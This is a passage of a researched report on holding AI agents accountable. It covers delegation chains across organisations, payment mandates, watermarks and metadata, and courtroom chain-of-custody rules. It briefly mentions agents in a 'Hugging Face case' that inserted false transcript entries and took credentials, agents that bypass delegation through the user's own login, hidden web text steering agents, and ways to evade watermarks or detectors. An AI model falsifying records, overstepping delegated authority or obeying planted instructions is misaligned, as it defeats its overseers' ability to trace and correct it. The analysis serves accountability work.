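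The airline could check with the server that issued the first grant, but this would slow down every booking and make the airline depend on another company's server. That company would also learn where its customers' agents were shopping. The airline could avoid these problems by checking saved copies of the grants, but it may then miss a recent cancellation. Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism lets a service locally check a whole chain from another organisation and also supports cancellation and a joint audit.

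An agent's authority needs limits beyond how much it can spend. The agency's agent may have permission to cancel bookings in general, but it should cancel only the bookings of the traveller it is acting for. Otherwise, someone could trick it into cancelling a stranger's flight. Giving the agent all of the traveller's permissions would prevent this mistake, but anyone who took control of the agent could then do everything the traveller can. Reece therefore wants services to check both the agent's permission and the user's.

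### Organisations with no common root of trust

The assistant's maker, the agency and the airline would probably each have their own authorization server. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to carry authority from one server to another. The assistant asks its own server for a signed grant addressed to the agency's server, then exchanges the grant there for an access token that the agency accepts. By August 2026 the specification had passed IETF review and was waiting for final editing.

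This works only if the agency's server already trusts the keys of the assistant's server. An agency can arrange that trust in advance with airlines it deals with every day, but the assistant may have found the agency only a minute ago.

The traveller's identifier can also change between organisations. In one example from Schwenkschuster and colleagues, "johndoe@a.example" becomes "doe.john@b.example" in the other organisation. Either server may also remove details that the recipient does not need, which protects privacy. But an investigator may then need both organisations' records to show that the two names belong to the same person. The signed chains that Prasad and colleagues propose do not remove this need, because the signatures do not link the old name to the new one.

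According to Reece, software can fetch an unfamiliar organisation's keys automatically, but somebody still has to establish that the keys belong to that organisation. Once a company has done this, signed records can connect the organisation's old keys to its new ones, so the company doesn't have to repeat the check each time the keys change.

### Where the chain breaks

A well-designed delegation chain cannot keep authority traceable if agents do not use it. In the simplest case, agents share a service account, so the airline cannot tell one of the agency's agents from another. The shared Artifactory credential caused the same problem in the Hugging Face case.

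Independent figures on credential sharing are scarce. The survey of shared keys cited by Otsuka and colleagues depends on respondents knowing how their agents log in. Among more than 5,200 open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, according to an analysis described on the developer blog IAMDevBox. These figures are better evidence that few of these tools can receive an OAuth delegation chain than that agents share keys, since an operator can give each agent its own static key.

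An agent that uses its user's own login bypasses the delegation chain. Perplexity's Comet assistant, for example, worked inside the customer's existing Amazon session. An agent might hold a token limited to booking economy seats and still buy a business-class ticket through the traveller's logged-in browser, without using the token. Reece adds that if an agent has the user's own credentials, no record can prove that a person, and not the agent, approved an action.

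Many shops also have no OAuth server and recognise customers only by a session cookie, as Sweeney (2026), an engineer building a delegation product, pointed out on an IETF mailing list. These shops' logs show only the customer's session, whichever agent is using it. Sweeney asked for a receipt that records the contents of each action even when the shop does not support OAuth. Such a receipt would help the operator reconstruct a purchase, but the shop would have nothing of its own to compare it with.

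A sub-agent with no identity of its own creates a different gap. If the assistant starts a sub-agent to compare fares and lends it the assistant's token, the agency attributes everything the sub-agent does to the assistant. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that people at the IETF's November meeting were still discussing whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance.

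In *AGTP Identifier Chain*, Hood (2026) proposes putting an agent identifier and an owner identifier on every request, and having services refuse any request that lacks either one. This would make the responsible person much easier to find, but also much easier to track. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and lets the traveller attend a job interview without their employer finding out. The travel agency needs to know that the agent is authorized to book the flight, but it may not need to know who the traveller is.

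### Payment mandates

Payment schemes have gone furthest in recording what a user authorised, partly because banks and card networks already have procedures for disputed charges. A payment mandate is a signed record of a purchase the user approved, or of the conditions under which an agent may buy something.

Google published the first version of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Under AP2, if the traveller is present, the merchant signs a cart that lists the item, the price and the refund terms. The traveller reviews the cart on a trusted device and signs it with a key stored on that device. The merchant can then check that the traveller signed the same cart the merchant offered.

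If the traveller will not be present for the purchase, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It might allow the agent to buy one refundable economy ticket for up to £300 before Friday. The merchant compares the proposed purchase with these conditions and can ask the traveller to confirm it if the match is unclear. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and bank that an agent was involved and whether the traveller was present.

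These records would help in a dispute over the business-class ticket. If the traveller had signed a cart for business class, they would find it hard to argue that the agency had changed the order. If they had signed a cart for economy, the agency would have to explain the difference. If they had signed only an intent mandate for economy, investigators would examine the assistant and whether the merchant had checked the conditions properly. Who bears the loss depends on the law and the card network's rules, not on the mandate.

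A mandate's value depends on the approval behind it. Reece notes that a signature can show which details the system committed to presenting, but not what the person noticed or understood. People could also disagree about what an instruction to find something "cheap" allows. If the traveller pays the agency, which then pays the airline, the traveller's mandate covers only the first payment, so someone would still need to record what the agency ordered from the airline.

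Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token that stands in for the card number, so Mastercard's network can recognise that agent's payments. Its Verifiable Intent framework adds a signed record that connects the shopper's instructions to the purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of web signature as Web Bot Auth. The merchant checks the agent's signature with a key from Visa's directory and learns whether the agent is there to browse or pay. The signature identifies an agent that Visa recognises, but it isn't a signed order from the shopper.

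The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, wants common standards for these approvals. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, lists AP2 and Verifiable Intent as contributions to that effort. He writes that Mastercard's Agent Pay already supports purchases in travel and retail, and that Visa's data show agent payments moving from pilots to deployment within a year. Agents are therefore making live payments on both networks, but neither statement shows how many of those payments included a mandate signed by the user.

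### When an agent combines several parties' instructions

Records often fail to trace contaminated food to its source when a firm has mixed its supplies. The same can happen when an agent combines instructions from several people. Suppose two colleagues ask a travel agency to book them on the same flight, one in economy and the other in business class, and the agency's agent places a single order. The standard token has one subject, so it can represent only one of the colleagues.

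Prasad and colleagues allow a chain to split into several tokens, but they do not define how to merge chains. Each token proves one path and does not rule out others. The agency's agent could make a separate request for each traveller or record which two authorisations went into the joint order. A food processor keeps a similar record when it links a new lot code to the codes of the lettuce it shredded.

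Data from other parties is harder to trace than instructions. The agency's agent might read a web page that falsely says economy is sold out, or one with hidden text telling agents to choose business class. The page's publisher delegated no authority, so it is not part of the chain of delegation. An investigator could verify every link from the traveller to the airline and still miss the party that caused the wrong purchase. A list of everything the agent read would narrow the search, but it might not show which page changed the agent's choice. A copy of the traveller's original order would at least show that the ticket was wrong.

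### Reading the chain and correcting it

Like food investigators, people tracing an agent's actions need records that different firms can read, and agents' records do not yet meet this need. Schwenkschuster and colleagues do not define a format for the details that organisations pass to each other, and they warn that both sides must agree on what those details mean. For example, two companies might differ on whether a "book" permission includes the right to change a flight. AUDIT, an IETF working group proposed in May 2026, would define common formats for recording delegation.

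Tracing could be faster with agents than with food firms, because a token that lists every actor lets an investigator contact the assistant's operator directly, without first asking the airline and then the agency. But this works only if somebody saved the token or its contents before it expired and the server did not hide the earlier actors. The operator also has to respond, and none of these technical standards can compel it to.

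Investigators correcting a wrong answer need to be careful with missing records, because an honest operator may have lost one in a server crash, or its agent may have used a website that accepts only cookies. Hood's proposal, however, treats a break in the chain as evidence of forgery or omission. If the assistant's operator has no record of what it sent to the agency, the investigator should keep considering both companies.

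## Does the origin of an agent's output survive copying and editing?

When part of a delegation record is missing, an investigator may still have something the agent produced, such as an email, a picture or code. A mark on that output could show where it came from, if the mark survives copying and editing. AI companies mainly mark output with signed metadata, which is a note attached to a file, and watermarks, which are patterns in the content itself.

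### A signed note attached to the file

Content Credentials is the main standard for signed metadata. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees it. When an AI system creates a picture, its software records this in a note and signs the note together with a hash of the picture. Anyone with a tool that supports C2PA can check the signature.

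The signature on this metadata only makes alterations detectable, although newspapers and companies often call the metadata tamperproof. Removing the metadata entirely leaves an ordinary file with nothing to check. This often happens by accident. A screenshot creates a new file without the metadata, and re-saving a picture or converting it to another format can also remove it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

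### A pattern in the words or pixels

A watermark is harder to remove by accident. Google's SynthID puts one in images, video and text, and Anthropic uses a version of the text method for Claude.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally suitable candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can work out which word the key would have produced each time and count how often the text matches.

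Suppose every choice is between two equally good words. A person's writing would agree with the key about half the time by chance. If a passage contains 20 choices, the odds of all 20 agreeing by chance are about one in a million. Suppose instead that a passage contains 100 choices and an editor rewrites half of it. The 50 untouched choices still agree, and so do about 25 of the rewritten ones, for a total of 75. The odds of getting at least 75 by chance are about one in 3.5 million, so the watermark is still detectable. But a quoted sentence with only five choices would agree completely by chance once in 32 times, so a match in such a short quote is very weak evidence.

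In real text, the candidate words are rarely equally likely, and changing one word also disrupts the check on the next few, because that check depends partly on the changed word. The watermark is weaker when the model has little choice of words, as when it states facts or proofreads text that is nearly all the writer's own. Code also has a weaker watermark than most text because much of it has to be exact.

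| What happens to the output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of a picture | Lost | May survive, because it is in the picture |
| Re-saving or compressing a picture | Often lost | Designed to survive |
| Cropping a picture | No longer matches, unless the editing software signs a new note | Designed to survive |
| Copying and pasting text | Stays behind with the file | Travels with the words |
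| Quoting a sentence or two | Stays behind with the file | Usually too short to detect |
| Lightly editing text | Stays behind with the file | Weaker, but probably detectable |
| Rewriting every word | Stays behind with the file | Lost |

The entries for pictures rely on Google's description of SynthID, summarised by The Intercept (2026), which says the watermark should still be detectable after several saves or a post on social media. The entries for text rely on Anthropic, which doesn't say how many words an editor would have to change to remove the watermark. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, gave 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, as the length below which a watermark would affect a text's quality.

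An operator can also weaken the watermark without editing the text. Text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if the operator changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

Watermarks can also disappear when one agent rewrites another's text. If one agent writes a report with Claude and another rewrites it with a different company's model, the new wording removes Claude's watermark and may add the second company's. An investigator would then identify the last model to handle the text rather than the one that first wrote it. A watermark can also make a person's work look like a machine's. If someone writes an essay in French and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries Claude's watermark, although the ideas are the writer's.

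### What social platforms do with the marks

In October 2025 a reporter made a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that it had a Content Credential, which included the phrase "Issued by OpenAI". The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that the newspaper posted the video to eight platforms with their default settings, and all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and the notice did not mention AI. YouTube's owner, Google, sits on C2PA's steering committee, as do Meta and Microsoft, which together own three of the large social platforms.

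Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that year. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved, and that the result depended partly on the device used for the upload. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, pointed out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools.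 Some failures began before the upload, since Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to files from meta.ai.

Indicator counted labels, whereas the Post also checked whether the credential was still in the file. The difference matters to an investigator because a platform can read a credential, show a label and then delete the credential. Viewers learn that the video came from an AI system, but anyone who downloads it has no signature to check and may not be able to tell which company issued it. The investigator would have to ask the platform what the original upload contained.

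YouTube has since begun adding labels automatically when it detects significant use of AI. Creators can dispute a label unless C2PA metadata confirms that AI made the whole video, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. That gives anyone who wants to avoid the label a reason to strip the metadata before uploading.

### How coding agents sign their work

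Programmers save changes to a shared project as commits, each with an author and a short message. A pull request asks the project's maintainers to accept one or more commits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a line beginning "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the commit message, and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, displays Claude as a co-author. Some other agents leave a link to their website or post from an account their maker controls. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) used marks like these to find 2,830,284 pull requests by agents. It warns against relying on account names alone, because some agents post under the user's own login.

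The lines that credit a coding agent in a commit are ordinary text, so anyone can delete or invent one. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its line with any text, and that Cursor, another coding agent, lets them turn its line off. In three consecutive releases, Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, changed its default for naming GitHub's Copilot as a co-author. A fall in the number of commits with these lines might therefore reflect a new default rather than less use of agents.

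Nobody knows how many agent commits lack a mark, because an unmarked one looks like a person's. *AgenTag* (2026) found that in one widely used dataset, at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human work included a disclosure of an agent's help. That figure excludes pull requests from people who used an agent without disclosing it.

Disputes over unmarked code can be hard to resolve. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no mark identifying an agent, and nothing else in the record resolved the dispute.

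### Can software recognise unmarked code?

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether detectors could tell agent commits from human ones when the identifying marks were hidden, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. They trained the detectors on some projects and tested them on others. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector gave the agent's the higher score about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

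This result is less useful than it sounds because agent commits were rare, making up 5.9% of the test set, or 590 in every 10,000. At its chosen threshold, the detector would find about 290 of these and also flag about 590 commits labelled as human, so two out of three flags would count as wrong. Some of those might be correct, since "human" here means only that the researchers found no agent's mark. *AgenTag* reports much better results from the text of pull requests, but it tested equal numbers of human and agent contributions, which makes false alarms look less common than they would be in practice.

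The detectors also relied heavily on the length of agents' messages. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits only with human ones of similar size from the same project, language and month, the best detector's success rate fell from 86% to 60%. If that detector had not been trained on Claude Code, it was barely better than guessing at recognising it. An operator could therefore evade much of the detection by telling an agent to write shorter messages.

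Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help maintainers decide what to review first but can't replace a record made at the time of the commit. Even that record has limits, because people later edit what agents write. In an earlier study they cite, 45.1% of the accepted pull requests from Claude Code needed further changes.

### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make the marks detectable. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

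The marking duty leaves out much of what agents do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude source code, browser actions and messages that pass only between agents. For example, an order that an agent sends to another company's agent does not need a mark, although an email it sends to a customer does. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the law means.

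The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the code generally calls for at least two layers of marking because no single technique is good enough. In practice this means signed metadata and a watermark. Signatories also promise to keep existing metadata when their AI systems transform a file, where technically feasible, and to forbid users from deliberately stripping it.

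People who receive a suspicious text still have to know which company's detector to try, because each company has its own key. IPTC notes that signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors or add a public sign showing which one to use. Anthropic has a free checker for files, but for now offers its text detector only to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some companies checking their own output.

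Article 50 does not require social platforms that only distribute other people's content to preserve the marks, although the European Commission strongly encourages them to. The failures in the Post's and Indicator's tests could therefore continue even if every AI company complied with the article.

### Reaching the person behind the tool

A mark that survives usually identifies an AI tool or the company behind it. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key could reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. The watermark also would not distinguish between two agents that both run on Claude.

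This is partly a deliberate choice to protect privacy. The Commission's guidelines say that marking concerns how content was made, "not on who created the content", and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A separate part of the guidelines says that companies must design agents that deal directly with people to disclose whom they act for. But an agent can do this in a conversation, and the disclosure won't necessarily be included in a document it produces.

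The simplest way for companies to link an output to the user's account would be to put a random reference number in the signed metadata and let only the provider look up the account. This would keep the user's name private, but a screenshot would remove the number along with the rest of the metadata.

A provider could also give each customer a different watermark key. The investigator would then have to try every key, which makes false matches much more likely. In the simplified example above, 20 matching choices were enough because that many would match a particular key by chance only one time in a million. With a million customers, an unwatermarked passage would match about one of their keys by chance. Returning the risk to one in a million would take about 40 matching choices, so a passage long enough to identify the tool might be too short to identify the customer.

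The third option is for the provider to log its outputs, or fingerprints of them, against the accounts that requested them. The EU code treats this as optional, and the law firm PLMJ notes that logging suits text better, while fingerprints suit sound and images. An ordinary hash stops matching if someone changes a comma, so the provider would need to keep the text itself or use a fingerprint that tolerates small edits. The provider would also be storing much of what its customers write. If the account belongs to an operator with thousands of users, the operator's own records would still have to show which user the agent was working for.

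The account that submitted a piece of code is often easier to identify than the tool that wrote it. A developer who deletes the line crediting Claude from a commit message still submits the code under their own login, so the project's maintainers know whom to ask about it, even if they can't prove that an agent wrote it.

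## What makes a record good enough for a court?

An investigator may learn whom to ask about an agent's output from an account name or a surviving watermark. If that person denies responsibility, the dispute may reach a court, where the other side can question whether the record is genuine. Police and forensic laboratories, which have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies, rely on a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it.

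### From a bag of powder to a computer file

Suppose a police officer finds a bag of white powder in a car. The officer seals it in an evidence bag, writes the case number, date and place on the label, and signs across the seal. A storeroom clerk signs for the bag. At the laboratory, a chemist signs for it, checks that the seal is intact, takes a sample and reseals the rest. At trial, the prosecutor can show where the bag was on any day and who could have touched it.

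American courts tend to expect a fuller record of who has handled drugs than of who has handled guns, because an officer can recognise a pistol by its serial number but can't tell one white powder from another by sight. A computer file is more like the powder, since a slightly edited copy can look the same on a screen as an exact one.

Three documents set out how to handle digital evidence. ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline from 2012, covers finding, collecting, copying and preserving it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-86 in 2006 for organisations investigating computer incidents, and IR 8387 in 2022 for people who store digital evidence. For a laptop, the procedure would look roughly like this.

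| Step | What the investigator does | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Looks for devices and accounts that may hold evidence, and deals first with data that could soon disappear | Where the laptop was, and whether it was switched on |
| Collection | Seals the laptop and takes it away, or copies the data on the spot | Who took it, when and on what authority |
| Hashing and copying | Connects the drive through a device that prevents changes to it, makes a complete copy, and hashes both | The two hashes and the tools used |
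| Examination | Works only on a copy | Each action and its result |
| Storage | Locks the original away, and checks the hash again if the data move to a new disk | Each visit and each check |
| Transfer | Hands over the laptop or a copy | The time, the purpose and both people's signatures |

If the hash of a copy matches the hash of the original, the copy is exact. A later match shows that nobody has changed the data since the investigator computed the hash, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed the data before then. Anyone who can edit both the file and the list of hashes can alter the file and enter a new hash to match. Investigators can prevent this by writing the hash in a signed record and storing that record separately.

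An investigator usually can't seal the server where an AI agent runs, because it belongs to a cloud company and serves other customers. Someone at the company exports the logs instead, and the chain of custody starts with that export. ISO/IEC 27037 allows for unavoidable changes to evidence, as long as investigators record what changed, who changed it and why. But a careful record of the export would not have corrected the transcripts in the Hugging Face case, where some agents had inserted false entries before any investigator saw them.

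### Authenticating a record

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to authenticate an exhibit, which means offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, acknowledges in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that this is a low standard. Testimony from a witness familiar with the record is usually enough to meet it.

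Since December 2017, a party has been able to authenticate many computer records with a written certificate instead of a witness. For records generated by a computer system, Rule 902(13) requires a qualified person to certify that the system produces accurate results. For data copied from a device or file, Rule 902(14) requires a qualified person to certify that the copy is genuine, usually by comparing hashes. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

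Suppose the travel agency in the flight example wants to use its agent's log in court. An engineer could certify under Rule 902(13) that the logging system works, and a forensic examiner could certify under Rule 902(14) that the exported file matches the one on the server. The traveller could still argue that someone edited the log before the examiner arrived, or that the log is wrong about what the agent did. In a draft note to one of its proposals, Furman's committee emphasises that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and does not assure reliability.

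A gap in the chain of custody does not usually keep a record out of court. The judge only has to decide whether a jury could reasonably accept the record as genuine, so the jury normally hears about the gap and gives the evidence less weight. The US Supreme Court repeated this rule in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* in 2009 and added that prosecutors need not call everyone who handled an exhibit. A judge can still exclude a record if so much is missing that no reasonable jury could accept it as genuine.

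### Annie Dookhan's drug tests

In *Melendez-Diaz*, the court ruled that prosecutors could not prove a substance was cocaine with a laboratory's sworn certificates alone, because the defendant had a right to question the analysts who wrote them. The certificates came from a state laboratory in Boston where Annie Dookhan worked as a chemist from 2003 to 2012. She later admitted falsifying drug tests, which showed why that right mattered.

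Dookhan reported far more test results than her colleagues. She later admitted identifying some samples by sight and reporting them as tested. As a safeguard, a second chemist ran a confirmatory test on a machine. But Dookhan prepared the material for that test, and she admitted tampering with some samples so that a retest would match her results.

Even accurate custody records could miss this, because they showed who had a sample but not what Dookhan did at her bench. She also falsified the custody records. In June 2011 she took 90 samples from the evidence room without signing for them, and afterwards filled in the logbook with a colleague's initials. The laboratory discovered this, but prosecutors did not hear about it for months.

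Dookhan pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges that included tampering with evidence, and was sentenced to three to five years in prison. Working out which of her results were wrong was much harder, because she had handled tens of thousands of samples and retesting could not show whether she had contaminated one. In 2014 the state's highest court therefore ruled that defendants who had pleaded guilty did not have to prove misconduct in their own case if Dookhan had signed the certificate. In April 2017 it dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases.

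Massachusetts closed the drug laboratory in 2012 and moved the testing to the state police. A 2018 law created a board to oversee the state's forensic laboratories.

### The Post Office's computer records

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, had to use it to record their takings. If Horizon showed more money than was in the branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters itself. More than 900 people were reportedly convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025).

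English criminal law once required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, and courts fell back on a presumption that the computer had been working. A defendant can rebut this presumption with evidence of a fault, as the legal writer Mason (2025) explains in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. But subpostmasters could see only their own branch's records, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

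Before Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for data about errors in Horizon but did not get much of it. A jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

The evidence came out after 555 former subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The courts quashed some of the convictions individually, and Parliament quashed most of the others in an Act that became law on 24 May 2024.

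Massachusetts courts eventually presumed that Dookhan's work was unreliable because nobody could sort the good results from the bad. English courts had presumed that Horizon was reliable, although the subpostmasters were in no position to find its errors.

### Should courts presume that computers work?

The UK's Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between 21 January and 15 April 2025. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in policing, argued for moving the burden of proof to prosecutors and software developers, who would have to show that a system was reliable. It also argued that prosecutors should treat a system's known error rates as evidence that may help the defence.

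According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, the ministry warned that requiring more proof that computers work could slow down trials. It also argued that the Post Office injustices happened because people deliberately failed to investigate and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption could rule out such failures.

When a party produces no evidence about its computer's faults, the presumption that the computer worked properly hurts the defendant. If a new rule required the prosecution to show that the system worked, the missing evidence would instead hurt the prosecution, which is usually better placed to get the fault records. The rule could not stop someone determined to lie about the faults.

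Deciding which records the rule should cover is harder. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the ministry's consultation paper, distinguishes general digital evidence, such as text messages and photographs, from evidence that software has specifically generated. An AI agent's log could contain both. It might include a copy of a customer's email, which is general digital evidence, next to the agent's own summary of what the customer wanted.

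In July 2026 the government set out its plans for how prosecutors disclose evidence to defendants, promising clearer guidance, better training and a more intensive procedure for complex cases (*Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services*, 2026). These changes could help a defendant get fault records, but they do not alter the presumption that a computer was working correctly.

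### Proposed Rule 707 and AI as an expert witness

American rulemakers have been considering a similar problem with AI. An expert who testifies in federal court must use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Those requirements may not clearly apply if a party presents an AI system's conclusion without an expert. For example, a police officer might run a facial recognition program and report the match without knowing how the program works.

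Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same requirements to the AI output. Furman's committee published a version for comment in August 2025 and received 59 written comments. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 because AI output often works like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707*. Without the rule, parties could use AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing this kind of AI evidence. Owens contrasted a copy of a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, with an AI tool's analysis of which people in those contents are connected.

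The Justice Department responded that existing rules are adequate. In its letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, it predicted that Rule 707 would "create problems where few problems currently exist". Other critics objected to the wording. The published version covered "machine-generated evidence", and the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that this could literally include any computer printout.

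In May 2026 the committee changed the term to "artificial intelligence" and added a requirement to notify the other side. Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its result, though in exceptional cases the party could use other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee decided to consult technical experts before sending this version out for comment. That same month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

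Rule 707 would not cover most entries in an agent's log, because a record that an agent sent an order at 14:02 is not the kind of thing an expert testifies about. The rule might well cover an AI system's analysis of the log. If a party wanted to use a model's reading of the Hugging Face transcripts to show which agent stole the credentials, the draft rule would normally require an expert to show that the method was reliable.

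### How should courts deal with suspected fakes?

The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), for disputes over whether someone used generative AI to fabricate an exhibit. A party calling an exhibit a deepfake would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated. The party relying on the exhibit would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

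Under the draft, an incomplete record could help trigger the higher standard, as well as give the jury a reason to doubt the exhibit. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, proposed a list of facts that could support the initial challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent times, the absence of the original file, and gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone an opportunity to tamper.

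Supporters of a new rule say deepfakes are easy to make, hard to detect and very persuasive to juries. Under the present rules, a court might admit a video because a witness recognises the people in it, even if the witness has no way to tell that it is fake. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a forthcoming paper on the assumption behind these rules that judges and jurors can tell genuine material from synthetic, or at least know when they can't.

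Opponents reply that courts have always had to deal with forgeries and that few deepfake disputes have reached federal judges. In a survey, only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had encountered a deepfake challenge. But judges could not report fakes that nobody noticed. One judge described a case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to another person's indictment. Brinsa notes that nobody has established whether AI produced the recording.

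The Justice Department also doubted that the two-step procedure would work. If a fake is undetectable, the person it harms may be unable to find the evidence to challenge it. Capra accepted that this would be difficult, but suggested that the challenger could point to other signs, such as which device the file came from. The file's history would then be more useful than its appearance.

The committee heard from technical experts on 15 October 2026. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told it that no scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. However, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* said that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI evidence project. Lawyers had complained about the burden, and the rulemakers were struggling to define AI and to keep up with it.

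The Canadian Judicial Council advises judges to use the existing rules and assess a suspected fake by its chain of custody and the other evidence in the case (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In one Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected an unsupported claim that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. Ontario is also drafting rules on AI-generated evidence for its civil courts (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

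None of these proposals deals specifically with AI agents' logs. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity did not address whether an agent's log is reliable evidence. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could raise that question if it goes to trial and either side relies on the agents' transcripts.

### Testing a record

A good record covers every transfer, and each transfer is preferably signed by both the person handing over the evidence and the person receiving it. Dookhan could fill the gap in the logbook because she could write both parts herself. For an agent's log, one transfer that needs recording is the export from the operator's server, which is easy to overlook because no object changes hands.

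Any alteration to the record should also be detectable. If each subpostmaster had kept a hash of the branch's accounts at the end of every day, a later change by Fujitsu staff would have produced a mismatch. The hash would not have exposed a bug that made the accounts wrong before they were hashed.

Such errors are easier to find if the record is kept by someone independent of the person or system it describes. Dookhan reported on her own tests, and the Post Office prosecuted people with figures from its own system. An operator that logs its own agent's actions is in a similar position. In the flight case, the airline's copy of the agency's order would be more useful to the traveller than a second copy from the agency, because the agency could not have edited the airline's copy.

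The other side must be able to examine the method too. The draft note to Rule 707 advises judges to consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether the opponent has access to the system. Reproducing an agent's actions may be impossible, because the same model can respond differently to the same request and the websites it visited may have changed. The opponent would therefore need the agent's original inputs and outputs, including failed attempts, not just the entries the operator selected. Signing an agent's log makes later changes detectable, but it does not make the operator independent or require the operator to hand over the entries it left out.

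## Can a signed log show what an agent did?

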